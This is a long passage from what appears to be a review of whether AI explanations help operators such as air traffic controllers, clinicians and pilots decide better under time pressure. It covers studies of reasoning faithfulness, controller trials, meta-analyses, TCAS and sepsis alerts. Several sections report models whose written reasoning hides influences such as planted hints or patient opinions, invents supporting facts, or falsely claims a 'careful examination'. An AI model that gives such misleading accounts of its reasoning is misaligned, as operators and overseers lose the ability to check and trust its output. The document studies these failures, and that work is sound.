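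| Task | Accuracy without interference | Ignored the error | Corrected the error | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between ignoring and correcting errors depended heavily on the instructions given to the language model that did the sorting, but the last column did not. The working hardly constrained the answer on easy tasks but often did on hard ones.

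Suppose the controller notices that the model's written reasoning gives the wrong altitude for an aircraft. The advice may still be sound if the problem was easy for the model, but if it was hard, the wrong altitude may well have produced the advice. The controller can't tell which from the text, so it makes sense to distrust the advice and check it. This depends on the controller having time to read far enough to find the error.

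Jia and Mu emphasise that they tested only whether the answer depends on the text. Text can influence an answer without describing how the network computed the text or the answer.

### Newer models write less, and users see less of it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how well a second model could infer from Astra's written reasoning what Astra had done and what had influenced it. The second model did worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes wrote almost none.

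In one health test, researchers added a patient's opinion to the question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning looked independent of the opinion. Longer reasoning did not close the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. However, Astra cited the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than its predecessor did, so a clinician who reads only the answer might be better informed than before, even though the written reasoning became less informative.

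Astra's design also leaves some steps unwritten. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the network uses "recurrent depth", repeating internal computation before producing text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who said that the number of successive steps Astra can leave unwritten is not substantially larger than for GPT-4. If he is right, recurrent depth may have little to do with the decline that OpenAI measured.

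Operators often can't see a model's original written reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared suppliers' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default. A summary may drop the only sentence that mentions a hint, which may account for some of the cases where Dhoot found no mention of the hint in GPT-5.5's reasoning.

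The final answer can be even less complete. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the influential hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An operator shown only the answer and its stated reasons would miss nearly everything such a model had written about the hint.

### Comparing the text with the network

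Language models can to some extent predict whether they will answer a question correctly, according to work by Kadavath and colleagues that Young cites. These predictions could help an operator, but they don't identify what influenced an answer. Models also don't always act in line with the confidence they express, as Arcuschin and colleagues note in discussing a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. If a tool writes that it is "90% sure", its developer should check that such statements are calibrated.

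A model can also recognise faults in its working that it didn't mention when writing it. On a competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example, found that it failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every other case. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested could usually recognise such faults. Having a model check its working could therefore catch some bad arguments before an operator reads them, though it would add to the delay.

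Other researchers use probes, simple programs that learn to predict something from a network's internal numbers. Arcuschin and colleagues found that probes could partly detect a model's leaning towards yes or no before it had written any reasoning. They also cite a 2025 study by Cox, in which probes predicted models' answers before the explanations began. When Cox induced models to change their answers, their explanations could include invented facts that supported the new answers. Both studies are consistent with the idea that models sometimes reach a conclusion before they write the reasoning for it.

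But probes can mislead too. Jia and Mu's probe seemed to predict with 99.9% accuracy whether Gemma would ignore, correct or follow a planted error. They then found that their labels partly reflected the wording of the errors, and with better labels the accuracy was 75%. The probe also didn't give them a reliable way to control the behaviour. Pushing Gemma's internal numbers in the direction that the probe had identified had no effect, and a more elaborate version of this method changed only about a quarter of the cases in which Gemma followed an error.

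Anthropic's circuit tracing goes further by following a computation through the network. Jia and Mu write that it can distinguish real computation from rationalisation, but that it is laborious and limited to individual examples. Accident investigators might have time for it, but an air traffic controller would need the result soon enough to keep the aircraft apart.

### Too long to read, or too late to matter

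The models in Young's study typically wrote between 827 and 3,818 tokens of working per question, depending on the model. If a tool generated 100 tokens a second, the controller would wait 8 to 38 seconds for the answer to start, because the working comes first. Reading the working would take from two and a half to 12 minutes, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

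A 25-word reason written after the advice would take a third of a second to generate and about six seconds to read. That would suit a controller, but the reason can't have influenced advice that was already written. A short summary of the model's working is more likely to be faithful, though it comes after the same wait and may leave out what mattered. The fastest automatic systems have no time for either. Jabbari and colleagues reject language-model explanations for mobile-network control, where decisions take tens of milliseconds, partly because there isn't time and partly because the model might make the explanation up.

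In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts and proposed using generated text to answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?". For a change of dose, the text would connect the recommendation to the patient's kidney function and the usual protocol, whereas a feature attribution would give the nurse a column of numbers. The researchers acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is an open problem.

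This could help if the display presents the text as evidence about the patient or the traffic, and not as the system's own reasoning. The operator can check evidence. These invented examples show how far checking can go:

| Sentence on the screen | How the operator could check it |
|---|---|
| "The second aircraft is climbing through 28,000 feet" | Look at the radar |
| "Lactate has doubled since noon" | Open the patient's chart |
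| "This account logged in from a new country" | Search the access log |
| "The turn will leave seven miles" | Use a conventional program that projects both paths |
| "The climbing aircraft is the main reason for this turn" | No check available on the screen |

A false statement in any of the first four rows gives the operator grounds to doubt the advice. True statements are weaker grounds for trusting it, because the model may have chosen them to fit a conclusion it reached some other way, and the operator can't check what the text leaves out. Arcuschin and colleagues also conclude that written reasoning is better for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one.

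The last sentence is a claim about the model, so it needs the same kind of test as a conflict detector, which is to remove the climbing aircraft and run the model again. A language model's answers usually vary somewhat at random, as Gemini's did about the salt flat, so one extra run isn't enough. The program might run the model ten times with the aircraft and ten times without it. If the turn appeared nine times with the aircraft and twice without it, the aircraft clearly mattered, though it might not be the main reason. The runs could happen in parallel, but each would take as long as producing the original advice. If there isn't time for that, the designer should leave the sentence off the screen and show the controller where the aircraft is.

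## Do explanations help operators decide better in the time they have?

Even an accurate explanation of the system is useless to a controller who has no time to act on it. The case for explanations during live work therefore depends on evidence that they improve people's decisions. In most experiments they did not, although people often felt more confident or rated the system more highly. Most of the explanations that did improve decisions let people check the advice faster than they could have solved the problem themselves.

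### Errors caught and good advice refused

An operator can err by following an AI system's wrong advice or by rejecting its correct advice. An explanation can make one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common, so researchers testing explanations have to count both.

In an invented example, a controller receives 100 advisories, five of which are wrong. Explanations help the controller catch three of the five instead of one, but they also raise doubts about good advisories, so the controller refuses six of those instead of two. The last column shows a controller who accepts every advisory.

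| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advisories caught, out of 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong advisories followed | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Good advisories refused, out of 95 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Total mistakes | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Cost, if a missed error costs ten times a refusal | 42 | 26 | 50 |

Explanations increase the total number of mistakes, and accepting everything produces the fewest. But if a missed error counts as ten times as bad as a refusal, explanations reduce the weighted total from 42 (4 × 10 + 2) to 26 (2 × 10 + 6), and accepting everything becomes the worst policy. Explanations prevent two missed errors and cause four extra refusals, so they are worth having if a missed error is more than twice as bad as a refusal. That is almost certainly true when a missed error brings two aircraft too close together and a refusal means thinking of another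 turn, but it is less obvious for office heating.

Reading 100 explanations at six seconds each also takes the controller ten minutes, or five minutes for each extra error caught. In heavy traffic, the controller might have used that time to notice something more important on the radar.

Ratings of trust or confidence can't replace counts of correct decisions. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a three-by-three grid. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. A designer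 who measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations worked.

In two later experiments by the same team, the display that people trusted most also had the highest accuracy. But a designer can't know in advance whether ratings and accuracy will agree.

### Trials with air traffic controllers

The two main European projects on explaining conflict advisories mostly measured how controllers reacted to the advice, not how many errors they caught.

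*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) summarises the MAHALO trials, which involved 35 working controllers in two countries (36 in the paper's main text). The team first recorded how each controller solved conflicts and trained a model on those recordings. In the main trials, the advice followed the controller's own style, the average style of the group, or an optimised solution. The team also varied the display, from a bare recommended heading to a diagram with text.

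Controllers responded more positively when the advice left roughly the distance between aircraft that they preferred. Matching the group's average style brought no such benefit. Extra information made no reliable difference on average across all the kinds of advice, but it did have an effect in combination with style. When the display showed the spacing the system was aiming for, controllers could compare it with their own preference, and they liked the advice better if the two matched. The project's guidelines warn that extra information can also lower acceptance, presumably by making a mismatch easier to see.

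Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that controllers don't need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. That is hard to apply on a live shift, because the controller doesn't know in advance when the system is wrong. A tool that imitates a controller's habits may also copy their blind spots. The guidelines partly address this by recommending that a system look for the best solution, take the controller's preferences into account, and explain itself when it departs from them.

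The ARTIMATION project compared three displays. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, recruited 11 experienced controllers, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to finish their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and recombines possible solutions and keeps the better ones. The participants saw its proposal in one of these forms:

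- The "black box" display showed the new flight paths, the instructions to give and their order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come into conflict, based on the solutions that the program had tried.
- The storyboard showed the solution as a series of pictures, together with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller delayed.

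In each trial, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then had up to a minute with the display, though they could move on after 30 seconds. They then drew the solution they would use.

All 11 experienced controllers preferred the black-box display, mainly because they could decide faster with it. The heat map and storyboard did not make people feel that they understood the system better. On hard conflicts, people rated their understanding of why the system had generated the solution at an average of 3.44 out of 5 with all three displays. Controllers also worried that the heat map would hide information on the radar and that the storyboard could hold their attention while other traffic moved.

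Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a controller has very little time, and using them in training and after the work instead. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) make a similar recommendation in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, which combines the lessons of both projects. They think that for urgent decisions it would be enough to show the distance the system's advice would leave between the aircraft.

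These results support display transparency more than they support showing nothing. Despite its name, the black box display gave controllers the predicted paths and the closest distance, which they could check. However, the experienced controllers already used similar displays and had only a short introduction to the new ones. They also solved one conflict at a time, and the comparison of displays used their ratings, not how often they caught bad advice.

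Another part of ARTIMATION used SHAP, LIME and DALEX to explain predictions of take-off delays. Each tool showed bars for the factors that lengthened or shortened the predicted delay. Controllers preferred DALEX, but according to Fennedy and colleagues, they complained that the factors chosen by all three tools lacked operational relevance, a problem that more reading time would not fix.

A study of brain activity gives a more favourable picture of the heat map. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared it with the black box in what appear to be the same 21 people. Participants wore a headset that recorded the brain's electrical rhythms. The team calculated mental workload as

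theta activity at the front of the head ÷ alpha activity further back

because theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha tends to fall. By this measure, workload was lower with the heat map, by a similar amount for experts and students. The effect was small, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in the measurements. The heat map made no significant difference to how much people thought the tool would improve their work.

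Lower workload could mean that the heat map made the problem easier or that people thought less about it. Counting errors might have shown which. The questionnaire results are also hard to interpret. Cartocci and colleagues found that people were more willing to use the tool with the heat map, but Hurter and colleagues combined the same two questions and found that people rated the black box as significantly more acceptable.

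### Experiments that counted right and wrong decisions

Researchers outside air traffic control have more often separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. In one of the best-known comparisons, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions like those in the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test. About 100 people took part in each condition. The AI was right 84% of the time on reviews and 65% on logic, close to people's accuracy when working alone.

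Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. For logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers had adapted from a test-preparation book or written themselves. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer.

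The averages combine opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

The team also tested a display that added reasons for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have become suspicious without knowing the right answer. Similarly, a controller who rejects a turn still has to find another way to keep the two converging aircraft apart.

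People's opinions were again a poor guide to whether explanations improved their decisions. Of the participants who saw expert-chosen highlights in beer reviews, 70% said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the participants who saw highlights were not significantly more accurate.

Trained professionals can be misled too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that leaned towards diagnosing pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays.

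| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | up 2.9 percentage points |
| Standard AI with explanations | up 4.4 points |
| Biased AI | down 11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | down 9.1 points |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. Explanations reduced that loss by about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is a serious problem for using explanations as a safeguard. The heat maps could show that a model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray, but most clinicians did not use them to reject its diagnosis.

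### A large difference that became uncertain

Cohen and colleagues also compared written explanations with confidence scores, which gave the AI's probability for each possible answer. In their second experiment with visual puzzles, a separate group of 20 students saw each display. Every student worked on ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

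| Display | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and a written explanation | 101 of 120 (84.2%) | 13 of 80 (16.2%) | 114 of 200 (57.0%) |
| AI's answer and its probabilities | 91 of 120 (75.8%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 121 of 200 (60.5%) |

The original version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's mistakes, and described the probability display as significantly better. But it reported the same test statistic, 50.55, for both recovery from errors and overall accuracy, which would be a strange coincidence for two different measures.

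The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, keeps the percentages but reports p = .055 for differences in recovery across the conditions. This just misses the usual .05 threshold, and the revision no longer calls the differences significant. The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% could still be real, since groups of 20 are small. However, the display may not have caused it, because the two groups also saw output from different AI models.

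Even if the gap is real, its importance depends on how often the AI is wrong. It looks large when 40% of the advice is wrong but nearly disappears when only 5% is. Suppose people handled 100 advisories, five of them wrong, with the same error rates as these students. With explanations, they would fail to follow about 15 good advisories and miss 4.2 errors. With probabilities, they would fail to follow 23 good advisories and miss 3.1 errors. If a missed error counts ten times as much as a good advisory not followed, the weighted totals are 57 (15 + 42) with explanations and 54 (23 + 31) with probabilities.

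### What happens across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It expressed each difference as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

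Two years later, the same researchers reached a more hopeful result for generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for studies and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = .002).

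This is the broadest evidence in favour of explanations, but it is indirect. It mostly compares experiments that had explanations with experiments that did not, and these may have differed in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, did not correct for the number of factors they tested, and checked only small samples of the agents' work. The result is still plausible, because generative AI can write an argument that a person can follow, whereas many earlier explanations were highlighted words or columns of numbers.

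### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) suggests why the results conflict. It treats overreliance as partly a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, use the explanation to check it, or do the task themselves. An explanation should help if it makes checking much easier than doing the task and if being right is worth the effort of checking.

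They tested this with mazes, in which a simulated AI suggested the exit. Finding the way out of a difficult maze takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path hits a wall is quick. Explanations reduced overreliance in the hard mazes. When the researchers made the explanation harder to understand, people used it less and relied too much on the AI again. Bonuses for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

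*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person make a better decision only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this, because the person can check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction usually doesn't, because the prediction could be wrong even if the list is accurate.

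The projected paths in the controller's advisory are like the path through the maze in that the controller can compare them with the radar. A controller who read that closing speed contributed 60% to the recommendation would still have to work out whether the turn is safe.

The account fits several positive results. Cohen and colleagues repeated their comparison with LSAT questions and 80 students. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Across all questions, the figures were 72.5% and 48.5%. A reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question. In the visual puzzles, students had to translate sentences back into shapes and positions, which may have been as hard as solving the puzzle.

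*AI, Take the Wheel (2026)* also reports that when people answered questions with AI partners, explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between their own answer and the AI's by 12%. With such citations, people know exactly where to look. The experiment with unmanned vehicles fits this pattern too, since participants could compare the agent's reasons with what they knew of the commander's intentions. The heat maps on X-rays, which left clinicians with nearly all the work of diagnosis, also fit this pattern.

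The account is harder to reconcile with the LSAT results of Bansal and colleagues. Their participants could also check a short argument against the question, yet the arguments did not improve accuracy. Perhaps the two-sentence arguments were too short, or those for wrong answers were too persuasive. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 55.5% with explanations by human experts and 72.5% with the language model's. Both kinds of explanation were text about the same questions, so the account explains this difference only if one kind was much easier to check.

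If researchers decide that an explanation was easy to check only after seeing that it helped, their reasoning is circular and the account can fit any result. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this by deliberately varying the difficulty of the maze and the explanation. For a conflict detector, a developer could time controllers as they solved conflicts alone and as they checked advice with each display. If the account is right, controllers should catch the most errors with the display that saved the most time, which a separate trial could test.

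An explanation can also be easy to read but not useful for checking the advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling (2026)*, researchers tracked people's eyes as they considered AI advice about shift plans. When the screen showed an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They welcomed the explanations, but these did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or make them more confident in their decisions. The researchers suspect that reading the explanation replaced independent checking. The equivalent for a controller would be reading the reason for a turn instead of looking at the traffic.

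### What a deadline changes

Most of these experiments let people work at their own pace. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants took about 17 seconds per review and about a minute per logic question. Those times are similar to a controller's, but taking longer had no consequences, and participants had no other task waiting.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) studied deadlines in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* by giving people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance, which made some kinds more beneficial relative to others. People who tended to rely too much on the AI also used it differently from people who didn't. A display that does best in an untimed test could therefore be the wrong one for a control room.

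The cost-of-checking account suggests when an explanation should matter most. Suppose a controller needs 40 seconds to solve a conflict alone and eight seconds to check the system's solution with a good display. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them:

| Time left to decide | What the controller can do | Likely value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Accept or refuse on trust | None |
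| 20 seconds | Check the advice, but not solve the conflict | High |
| 2 minutes | Check the advice or solve the conflict | Moderate, mostly by saving time |

On this reasoning, a live explanation helps most when the operator has enough time to check an answer but not enough to solve the problem from scratch. A slow explanation loses this advantage. If the storyboard took 45 seconds to understand, the controller could solve the conflict faster without it and would be right to ignore it. This pattern remains a prediction, because the experiments described here did not vary the deadline, the difficulty of the task and the difficulty of checking together.

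If the controller in the table discovers with 20 seconds left that the turn is unsafe, they can't work out a replacement from scratch. The display would need to offer a second option that is also quick to check. The storyboard included an alternative, but controllers found the whole display too slow. The officers who supervised the ship planner liked having an alternative.

### From students and crowd workers to trained operators

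Air traffic controllers differ from people who classify beer reviews online, and the differences don't all point the same way.

Expertise should help operators recognise bad advice. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did better than people or AI alone on tasks where people were more accurate than the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the same experiment tested them on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

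In a simple two-aircraft conflict, a controller may be like the bird-watcher, but that is also when advice is least needed. An air traffic service would probably buy a tool for tasks it does better than controllers, such as handling conflicts among many aircraft. In those cases, the controller might be more like the person judging hotel reviews. Professional training doesn't reliably protect people from plausible errors, as the study of clinicians misled by biased AI showed.

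Operators may also gain more from AI than crowd workers do. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowd workers tended to benefit less than other participants. They may have had less reason to make an effort, whereas an operator has a strong reason, since a mistake could kill someone or end their career. However, many of the studies in *AutoAnalysis* involved work very different from live control.

Confident people may resist good advice as well as bad. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students whose own answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest, but only 35.9% of the time when it was highest. In the ARTIMATION trials, experienced controllers used their own solution as the standard for judging the AI's, whereas students treated the two more equally. Students also liked the heat map more than the controllers did, so a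 developer who tested displays only on students might choose one that experienced controllers would not want.

The biggest difference may be how rarely operators see an error. The AI in Cohen and colleagues' later experiments was wrong on 40% of the questions, so people were often reminded to be careful. A controller might use a good system for weeks without seeing a wrong advisory. Controllers in the ARTIMATION interviews feared that once they trusted such a tool, they would follow its suggestions without checking them. Laboratory results could therefore overestimate how many errors an explanation would help operators catch in ordinary work.

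Measuring properly whether explanations improve decisions takes many advisories. Suppose a trial compares two displays, and explanations raise the share of wrong advisories that controllers catch from 20% to 60%, as in the invented example. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 20 wrong advisories per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of the advice is wrong, that means 400 advisories per display. If explanations raised the share only from 20% to 30%, the trial would need about 290 wrong advisories per display, which means 5,800 advisories per display. With 35 controllers, each would have to handle about 166 advisories per display, under realistic traffic and time limits. Cartocci and colleagues note that working controllers are notoriously hard to recruit for experiments, which helps explain why researchers so often ask them what they think of a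 display instead of measuring their decisions.

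## Have operators accepted AI that does not explain itself?

Pilots, doctors and security analysts routinely use systems whose output comes with no reason, or with a reason they seldom read. They don't follow all of it, and whether they follow a given piece of advice often depends on what they can check for themselves. These systems are in live service, so they are a better test of whether operators will act on unexplained advice than interviews about an imagined tool.

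### Climb or descend, with no reason given

The largest example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners. When it issues a resolution advisory, the pilots hear a command such as "Climb, climb". A red arc on an instrument marks the rates of climb or descent to avoid, and a green arc marks the rate to fly. Another display shows nearby aircraft, mainly to help the crew spot them. None of this shows the crew why TCAS commanded a climb rather than a descent.

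European rules make the equipment compulsory, so its adoption did not depend on persuading individual pilots. Under international guidance, pilots should follow every advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends in its *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* that airlines train their pilots and make sure they understand the risks of responding wrongly.

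Even so, many pilots respond incorrectly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar recordings from Europe's busiest airspace. They first tested strictly whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, then applied a more lenient method that gives the pilot five seconds to react and allows for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

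Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet a minute when the pilot hears "Climb, climb". The required rate is a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, and both methods accept 1,200. But eight seconds after the command, the pilot has had only three seconds to manoeuvre, at about 483 feet a minute per second. The lenient method therefore expects

−1,000 + (3 × 483) − 300 ≈ 150 feet a minute.

A pilot who is climbing at 200 feet a minute by then fails the strict test and passes the lenient one.

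| Time after the advisory | Correct, strict method | Correct, lenient method | Right direction but too weak, lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% | 31.4% |
| 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% | 28.4% |

These figures include weak responses as well as refusals, so they don't show mass disobedience. By the lenient method, 86% of pilots were responding in the right direction after eight seconds. The other 14% did nothing, did the opposite or overdid the manoeuvre. But for plain commands to climb or descend, correct responses never exceeded 33% by either method.

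Radar can't show why a pilot ignored an advisory, so EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the European air traffic organisation, asked pilots. About 3,800 replied, of whom 1,387 had received an advisory in the previous five years. The study estimated that pilots had not followed about 11% of advisories. They gave these reasons in 131 cases:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The pilot saw the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye | 59 |
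| The advisory ended before the pilot could respond | 20 |
| The aircraft was close to the ground | 14 |
| The pilot did not trust the system | 6 |
| The aircraft was near a parallel approach or runway | 6 |
| A controller's instruction contradicted the advisory | 5 |
| Other reasons | 21 |

Distrust accounts for under 5% of the cases, and none of the categories is a missing explanation. But a pilot who trusts their own eyes over the command may not know something the equipment has calculated. In one incident EUROCONTROL describes, a crew ignored an order to descend because another aircraft was climbing from below, and they believed descending towards it would increase the risk. If the equipment predicted that the other aircraft would be above them by the time they met, an explanation saying so might have changed their minds. Training could teach the same point without using any of the seconds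 before a collision.

Seeing the other aircraft does not make it safe to disregard the advisory either. Another crew continued their approach because they could see the other aircraft, which then turned and descended towards them. Two of the seven most serious incidents in EUROCONTROL's sample of 90 involved a crew that did not follow an advisory.

The equipment has had faults of its own. An older version sometimes announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots responded by increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. The next version replaced this with "Level off, level off". It also fixed a flaw that could keep the equipment from reversing a bad command when two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. The new version still did not give pilots reasons for its commands.

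Efforts to improve compliance have also relied on training and automation. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that a training programme was effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews fly them. With the autopilot engaged, the aircraft can carry out the advisory itself.

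### A system that takes the controls

Fighter pilots had more reason to object to Auto-GCAS, the automatic ground-collision system on the US Air Force's F-16s. If an F-16 is about to fly into the ground, for instance because its pilot has passed out in a hard turn, the system briefly takes control and corrects the flight path. An unconscious pilot could not use an explanation.

*Distrust of Automation*, a 2021 presentation, reports that pilots fiercely resisted the system even though it could save their lives. It credits their later trust to interviews and surveys of pilots, visibility, repeated redesign, and design features such as transparency. Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust* also reports that pilots initially disliked a system that takes full control, and that it had saved four of them since 2014.

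The saves probably helped, since pilots could hear about colleagues who were alive because of the system. But four saves don't show how often it intervened needlessly, which would also affect trust. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the system's development and the views of its engineers. They attribute its success to innovative engineering and to a close match between the cultures of engineers and test pilots. This suggests that much of what led pilots to accept the system happened before most of them flew with it.

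TCAS and Auto-GCAS are conventional automation, not models that learned from data. Engineers can trace a bad advisory to the logic behind it and correct it, as they did with the failure to reverse commands. Instructors can also teach pilots what the equipment will do. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, is harder to read because it takes its advisories from a numerical table that engineers calculate in advance by optimisation. The aviation cases therefore show that operators will act without a reason on the screen, but not that they would accept a system that nobody could explain to them beforehand or to an investigator afterwards.

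### A sepsis score without a rationale

Hospitals provide a closer comparison, because some of their alerts come from learned models. Sepsis Watch, at Duke University's hospital, uses a deep neural network to calculate every hour how likely each adult patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built and introduced it. They deliberately did not try to explain its scores. Experts disagree about what counts as sepsis, and the standard treatment is the same whatever the cause. A one-page fact sheet for staff, modelled on a drug label, warned that the model gives no rationale for a high score.

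The emergency doctors did not see the Sepsis Watch screen. A specialist nurse watched it on a tablet, where patients with a score above 60% appeared in red, and phoned the doctor about each one. Only about 20% of these high-risk alerts were correct. The hospital had reason to worry about false alarms, because an earlier warning had popped up over 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. With Sepsis Watch, the nurse dealt with the alerts first, so doctors did not get more pop-ups.

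The developers put more than two years into the project, much of it spent on winning staff over:

- They trained the model on the hospital's own records and compared it with the methods other hospitals used.
- They presented individual patients to staff, including ones the model had got wrong.
- They ran the system silently for three months, while four clinicians who had helped design it learned how it behaved.
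- They registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside safety board, and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

The nurses then added a step that nobody had designed, reading through the patient's record before phoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output doesn't need to be explainable, but that a clinical decision does need a justification, and that getting from the output to a justified decision takes considerable work.

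This makes Sepsis Watch an awkward example of acceptance without explanation, because a nurse did give the doctors reasons, though about the patient and not the model. These reasons didn't necessarily reflect how the network reached its score, but the doctors could check them.

The account comes from the people who built the system, although an anthropologist with separate funding did some of the interviews and observed staff for over 30 hours. It also suggests that staff may have relied on the model too much at first and adjusted as they gained experience, so getting them to use it was not the only problem.

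### The starred measurements in TREWS

TREWS, a sepsis alert at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, has the best figures on use. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed it for two years:

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits screened | 469,419 | |
| Visits with an alert | 31,591 | 6.7% of visits |
| Alerts that a clinician evaluated | 28,243 | 89% of alerts |
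| Alerts that a clinician confirmed as sepsis | 10,644 | 38% of evaluated alerts |

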